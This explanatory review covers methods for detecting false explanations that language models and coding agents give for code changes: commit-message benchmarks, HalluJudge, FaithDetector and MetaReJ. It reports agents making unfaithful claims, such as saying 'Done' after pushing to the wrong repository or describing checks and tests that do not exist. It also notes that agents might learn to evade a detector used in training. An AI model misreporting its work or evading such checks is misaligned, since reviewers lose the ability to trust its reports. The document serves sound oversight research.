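Software can find many false explanations, but where they are rare, most of the explanations it flags would be true. On a benchmark of commit messages, six language models caught 64% of the false messages on average and wrongly flagged 14% of the true ones. If 1.7% of messages were false, which is the published rate for agents' pull requests, about one flag in fourteen would be right. Detectors that read the agent's log, or that question a model about the bug, can catch errors that the diff doesn't show, but they miss other errors.

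### Reading the message against the diff

Zhang and colleagues gave models a commit message and its diff and asked whether the two were consistent. To build the test, they drew 50,000 commits at random from an existing collection and had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify messages in the seven ways described earlier. Claude then screened the results by writing its own message for each diff. They kept an original message only if it meant the same as Claude's, and a falsified one only if it differed from Claude's while the original matched. This left 32,160 true messages and 19,967 false ones. The researchers read 700 of the falsified messages and confirmed that 694 were false.

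Six open-weight models judged every message five times, and the majority verdict counted.

| Model | False messages caught | True messages passed | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.9% | 89.1% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.1% | 89.5% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.9% | 81.7% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59.8% | 84.6% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 88.1% | 54% |
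| Average | 63.8% | 86.0% | 72% |

The first two columns reverse the paper's labels for recall and specificity, because its breakdown by type of error shows that they were swapped. The paper reports an average recall of 85.95% and an average specificity of 63.8%. Weighting Llama's catch rate for each type of error by the number of messages of that type gives 22.08%, which the paper lists as Llama's specificity. The same calculation for gpt-oss-20B gives 79.92%, which the paper also lists as that model's specificity. The published precision of 80.28% is therefore the share of unflagged messages that were true. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the precision of the flags.

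The correction reverses the paper's conclusion that models detect false messages more reliably than true ones. The swapped labels also don't fit another result in the paper. There were 1,507 messages that no model judged correctly, and 1,272 of them were false.

That result also limits what a project could gain by asking several models. If the six models made their mistakes independently, all six would miss a false message about 0.09% of the time. All six actually missed 6.4% of the false messages, nearly 70 times as many. Some false messages are evidently hard for every model to detect, so a vote among models would accept many of them.

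### Why most flags would be wrong

The benchmark's share of false messages, 38%, is far higher than any estimate for real pull requests. If *b* is the share of messages that are false, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, then the precision is:

> precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *s*))

The table applies this to 1,000 messages, using the average model's recall of 63.8% and specificity of 85.95%. The first row uses the published rate for agents' pull requests, and the second uses the rough upper estimate of 4.6%.

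| False messages in 1,000 | False messages caught | True messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 11 | 138 | 7% |
| 46 | 29 | 134 | 18% |
| 200 | 128 | 112 | 53% |

(With the labels as printed, the figures in the first and last rows would be 4% and 37%.)

A better prompt helps, but not enough to make most flags correct. Zhang and colleagues tried each model with four prompts, and the combination that worked best when false messages are rare was gpt-oss-20B with one true and one false example. It caught 74.5% of the false messages and accepted 93.6% of the true ones. If 17 in 1,000 messages were false, about 17% of its flags would be correct.

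Such a checker could still save a reviewer time. If each message takes three minutes to check and 1.7% of messages are false, reading only the messages that the average model flags would cut the time needed to find one false message from about three hours to about 42 minutes. But the reviewer would never see the 36% of false messages that the model misses, and may stop taking the flags seriously after a dozen false alarms.

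### The false messages that models miss

The models were worst at recognising a false statement of purpose.

| What was false | Messages | Caught, average of six models | Caught by gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | 189 | 73% | 90% |
| Component | 5,242 | 69% | 88% |
| Added a change that doesn't exist | 4,140 | 66% | 96% |
| Operation ("add" for "remove") | 6,856 | 66% | 75% |
| Left out a significant change | 176 | 64% | 81% |
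| Function name | 381 | 61% | 83% |
| Purpose | 2,983 | 47% | 52% |

Among the best models, gpt-oss-20B caught 96% of phantom changes and Kimi K2 caught 94%. These figures are encouraging because phantom changes were the most common mismatch in agents' pull requests. The figure for omissions is less reliable because it is based on only 176 messages.

A diff often doesn't contain enough information for a reader to judge whether a stated purpose is true. One commit to Apache Doris, a database, removed a line that developers had used to simulate a fault while debugging. The falsified message described this removal correctly but gave its purpose as "improved monitoring". gpt-oss-20B labeled the message consistent under all four prompts. In one answer, its justification was that the deleted line could have distorted the number the program reports, so removing it would make monitoring more accurate.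 The developers actually removed the line because it could cause a bug in a page. A careful person who had only the diff might well have accepted the false purpose too.

Models can also detect a contradiction and then dismiss it. In a commit to Weex, a toolkit for building mobile apps, the code attached a parent to an object called `domObject`, while the message said `renderObject`. When the prompt included examples, every model treated the two names as different terms for the same thing. Without examples, Kimi K2 detected the error. But it also reported a second inconsistency that didn't exist, because its input included only the changed lines and not the nearby code that created the object. Checking that false report would waste some of the reviewer's time.

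More context did not generally help. With 20 extra lines of code around each change, five of the six models caught fewer false messages, and Mistral caught 45.5% of them, down from 59.8%. With the examples, five of the six models passed more true messages but also missed more false ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. With it, Kimi K2 caught 92.5% of the false messages, up from 85.1%, but the share of true messages it passed fell from 82.7% to 77.6%.

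### Manufactured errors

Claude produced every false message in the benchmark by following a rule, and its screening probably made the test easier. A falsified message survived only if Claude could distinguish it from Claude's account of the diff, so the benchmark lacks errors that Claude couldn't detect. The screening also removed 17,840 of the 50,000 original messages because they didn't match Claude's account. Some of those were probably false, but others may have been brief or given a reason that the code doesn't show. Real projects contain plenty of such messages, and a checker might flag many of them as false.

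The benchmark's messages averaged 85 characters and its diffs 36 lines. Agents' pull-request descriptions are often several paragraphs long, and one false sentence is harder to find among ten true ones. An agent's false description may also come from the same misunderstanding as its patch. For example, an agent may write a check for two dots and say that the code "checks it against the upload directory". A falsified message about a person's correct commit has no such connection with the code. Agents also make some cruder mistakes than Claude's rules allow, such as describing a change when the diff is empty. The benchmark can rank models and prompts, but its rates don't reliably predict how well a checker would do on agents' descriptions.

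### Warning signs in the numbers

An approach that needs less computation is to calculate measures that might be related to errors, without asking a model for a judgment. Liu and colleagues tested 26 such measures on commit messages they had labelled from three small models. Two compare the message with one that a person wrote for the same change. Three measure the similarity between the embeddings of the message and the code. The other 21 use a language model's internal values to estimate its confidence in each word it wrote and how much the changed lines influenced the text.

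The researchers scored each measure by its *ROC-AUC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hallucinated message a higher score than a randomly chosen accurate one. Guessing would score 50%. The best single measure for commit messages reached 61.7%, and a regression that combined several measures reached 75.3%. Together, the measures that need no human-written message did almost as well as the full set.

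The best single measure was the similarity between message and code. Unexpectedly, the hallucinated messages were on average more similar to the code than the accurate ones. A model that misreads a diff may still fill its message with names from the code. This is further evidence against treating a high similarity score as a sign of accuracy.

A ROC-AUC of 75.3% means that the combined score puts a hallucinated message and an accurate one in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues report that the regression was 78% to 79% accurate with the two best sets of measures, but a program that called every message accurate would have scored about 79%, because only about 148 of the 717 messages were hallucinated. The regression may also do worse on other messages, since it was fitted to these same labelled ones, which small models wrote.

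Some of the measures need a model's internal probabilities, which companies don't always provide. The researchers avoided this problem by using one model to analyse another's text. That makes the method practical, but the second model's confidence is only an indirect sign of the first one's mistakes.

### Checking comments claim by claim

*HalluJudge* checks review comments written by a language model, a task similar to checking descriptions of fixes. A comment fails if any of its claims lacks support in the diff. The judging model rates the comment from 0 (every claim supported) to 4 (none supported) and gives its evidence.

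The most successful prompt had the model first assume that the comment was supported and look for evidence, then assume the opposite. The model next matched each sentence with lines in the diff, and finally identified which claims would need information from elsewhere. With Google's Gemini 3, this prompt's precision, recall and F1 were all 0.85, at about 1.4 cents per comment. A plain request for a rating cost 0.9 cents and had an F1 of 0.82, so the extra steps raised F1 by only 0.03.

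The test used 143 comments from Atlassian, a software company. Two annotators had judged 32 of them to be hallucinated. A recall of 0.85 isn't possible with 32 hallucinated comments, because catching 27 gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. The published figures are therefore probably averages over the hallucinated and non-hallucinated comments, or over several runs. If they are averages weighted by group size, a program that flagged no comments would have a recall of 0.78, and 0.85 would be a modest improvement.

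The comparison with developers' reactions is also weaker evidence for *HalluJudge* than it seems. Developers had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 557 comments, and 66% had a thumbs-up. Among the comments that *HalluJudge* passed, the share was 67% to 72%, depending on the model and prompt. The paper calls this good alignment, but removing the comments *HalluJudge* rejected would have raised the approval rate by at most about six percentage points. Developers can also dislike a comment that is true but trivial, so their reactions are a rough test of a program that looks only for unsupported claims.

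### Reading the agent's log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check the closing and progress reports they studied for false claims. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report, along with the conversation and command log up to that point. It picks out the claims that can be checked, compares each with the log, and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions follow the eleven kinds of false claim the researchers had found in a separate collection. It has no access to anything that happened after the report, such as a user's complaint.

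The researchers compared it with simply asking GPT-6 Astra, which had access to the same logs, to find unfaithful claims in the same reports.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Recall | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 95.8% |

These are the best results of any detector described here, and the comparison suggests that it helps to tell a strong model what to look for. Yang and colleagues note that the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their list. If only 1.7% of the claims had been unfaithful, instead of about a fifth, about 40% of FaithDetector's flags would be right, compared with 7% for the average commit-message checker, though the two tests used different material and models.

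In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load as the user reaches the bottom. The code actually loaded more only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the false claim, but the plain request turned up nothing clearly wrong.

FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one false alarm, an agent reported that `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript packages, had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file was there. A detector this strict would flag many ordinary reports or push agents to run pointless checks.

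The study warns that the labels may share errors with the detector, which is the main reason for caution. If the annotators and the detector overlooked the same false claim, it wouldn't count as a miss. The recall of 87.0% is therefore the share of known false claims that the detector caught.

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a detector to give agents feedback during training, but they warn that agents might then learn to evade it. They also propose a score that penalises reports that omit real progress.

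### Questioning the model about the bug

These checkers cannot tell whether a diagnosis that agrees with the diff is correct. MetaReJ, from Nguyen Tung and colleagues, tries to do this by testing whether the model that wrote the explanation contradicts itself. A model that understands a bug should identify the same bug in a rewritten program and determine that a different bug needs a different repair.

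MetaReJ has four steps:

1. **Rewrite the buggy program.** A program applies some of 40 rewrites that keep the code's behaviour, such as turning a list of conditions into nested ones, and some of 20 that alter it, such as changing `>=` to `>`. The first set should have the original bug, and the second should have a different one. MetaReJ runs the tests to confirm this. An equivalent variant must fail the same tests as the original, and a non-equivalent one must fail different tests. It then selects *N* varied examples of each.
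2. **Ask for an explanation of each variant.** The model that wrote the original explanation receives each variant with its own original patch and explains how to repair the variant.
3. **Ask whether each new explanation applies to the original program.** The model can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The answer should be "yes" for the equivalent variants and "no" for the others.
4. **Average the contradictions.** A wrong answer scores 1, "not sure" scores 0.5 and an expected answer scores 0. MetaReJ divides the total by 2*N* and flags the original explanation if the result is above 0.5.

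The researchers use *N* = 5, so checking each explanation requires ten new explanations and ten yes-or-no answers. The following answers are invented to show the calculation.

| Variants | Expected | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equivalent | Yes | Yes, no, no, not sure, yes | 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 |
| Five non-equivalent | No | Yes, yes, no, yes, not sure | 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 |

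The total is 6, so the score is 6/10 = 0.6 and MetaReJ flags the explanation. If one of the three wrong "yes" answers in the second row had been "no", the score would be exactly 0.5 and the explanation would pass. A model that answers "yes" to every question is right about all the equivalent variants and wrong about all the others. It also scores exactly 0.5, so it would pass without understanding the bug.

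For JacksonCore-8, the bug in a Java library where ThinkRepair missed the check for `null`, Nguyen Tung and colleagues show one variant of each type. ThinkRepair wrongly classified its explanation for the equivalent program as not applying to the original, and its explanation for the different bug as applying, so it scored 1. ReInFix, which had found the real cause, classified both correctly and scored 0.

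### How well MetaReJ works

On the 1,756 labelled explanations, incorrect ones had an average score of 0.73 and correct ones 0.10, so the contradictions do carry information. The researchers summarise the results with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures the agreement between the verdicts and the labels. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and it takes all four outcomes into account:

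> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For ReInFix, the published rates imply that MetaReJ flagged about 203 incorrect explanations (true positives, TP) and 27 correct ones (false positives, FP). It passed about 203 incorrect explanations (false negatives, FN) and 278 correct ones (true negatives, TN). These counts give a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.43.

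| System | Precision | Precision if every explanation is flagged | Recall | Specificity | MCC | Passed explanations that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 72% |
| MORepair | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 50% |
| ReInFix | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 42% |

(The third and last columns are calculated from the counts and the published rates. MORepair's published precision of 0.91 doesn't fit its recall and specificity, which imply about 0.86.)

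Most of the explanations in this set were incorrect, so high precision was easy to achieve. Labeling every ThinkRepair explanation incorrect would give 87% precision, and MetaReJ reaches 96%. MetaReJ adds more for ReInFix, where labeling every explanation incorrect would give only 57% precision.

The last column matters most to a reviewer who reads only the explanations that pass MetaReJ. After MetaReJ removed the suspicious explanations, 72% of ThinkRepair's remaining ones were still incorrect, as were 42% of ReInFix's, so a pass is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. If only 10% of a newer system's explanations were incorrect, and MetaReJ had the same recall and specificity as for ReInFix, about 38% of the explanations it flagged would be incorrect.

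The researchers compared MetaReJ with three methods designed for general questions, including SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model the same question repeatedly and looks for disagreement. None had an MCC above 0.17. But these are weak baselines for a reviewer who could have a strong separate model read the bug, the patch and the explanation and give a verdict. None of the three methods does that, so it isn't clear whether MetaReJ's elaborate questioning would do better.

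The closest test replaced the model only in the third step, where Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than the ones in the repair systems, judged whether each new explanation applied to the original program. The MCC fell to between 0.25 and 0.36 for all three systems. The researchers suggest that an outside judge adds its own mistakes, while a model's contradictions show the limits of its own reasoning.

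The method also takes a lot of computation, roughly 30,000 tokens per explanation, or perhaps 20,000 words of reading and writing. It needs a buggy program that it can rewrite, compile and test. That is feasible for a function in a Java library, but much harder for a bug that depends on several services or a particular browser.

### Models that defend their mistakes

MetaReJ fails most often when a model is consistently wrong. For example, ThinkRepair's explanation for Lang-12 attributed the bug to a condition on two numbers instead of the missing check on a list of characters. The model could give that same cause for every equivalent variant and accept each explanation as applying to the original. If it also rejected its explanations for the non-equivalent variants because they described other faults, it would score 0, the same as a model that understood the bug perfectly.

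Nguyen Tung and colleagues found this pattern when they examined the errors by hand, and they describe it as a known weakness of methods that look for disagreement among a model's answers. These methods measure consistency, so they miss a mistake that the model repeats in every answer.

False explanations may become harder to detect as models improve. MetaReJ caught 50% of the incorrect explanations from ReInFix, which used the strongest model of the three systems, compared with 70% and 72% for the other two. A stronger model may give more consistent answers even when it is wrong. But ReInFix also works differently from the other two systems, and nobody has tried MetaReJ on a leading model of 2026.

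### What each checker can't see

A checker can only catch an error that its evidence reveals. The table shows what would expose five false or misleading statements. Three come from real cases, and the other two are the description of the one-line patch to `upload_path` and a sentence a model might have written about Kimi's XWiki patch.

| Statement | What would expose it | Could a checker described here catch it? |
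|---|---|---|
| "Adds regression tests for traversal attempts" | The diff, which has no tests | Yes, by comparing the text with the diff |
| "Done", after a push to the wrong repository | The log and the state of the pull request | FaithDetector could, if the log shows where the push went |
| Lang-12's wrong diagnosis | Knowledge of the bug | MetaReJ could, if the model contradicts itself |
| "Improved monitoring", for the Doris commit | The original bug report | No, unless it received the report |
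| "The function now checks whether the account is disabled" | The file that defines the account's properties | No, unless it received that file or the result of an attack |

The last case shows why a checker's access to the project may matter more than its skill. Kimi's diff seems to support the sentence, so even a checker that read the diff perfectly would accept it. Running the attack against the patched program would reveal the error.

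Another limitation of MetaReJ is that its score, as the paper defines it, does not use the original explanation. The model receives its own patch and the rewritten programs, and then judges its new explanations. If the same model had described the same patch once accurately and once by claiming a nonexistent check, both descriptions would get the same score. MetaReJ estimates whether the model understands the bug, so a project would still need another checker to compare the original explanation with the diff.

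Omissions are hard for all of these methods to detect. FaithDetector and *HalluJudge* start from the claims in the text, which don't include effects the text never mentions. Only the commit-message benchmark tests for omissions, using those 176 messages, and there the missing change is visible in the diff. The refusal of `notes..txt` is harder to detect because the one added line doesn't contain that file name. A checker has to come up with a legitimate name containing two consecutive dots, work out how the new code handles it, and then notice that the description omits this effect.
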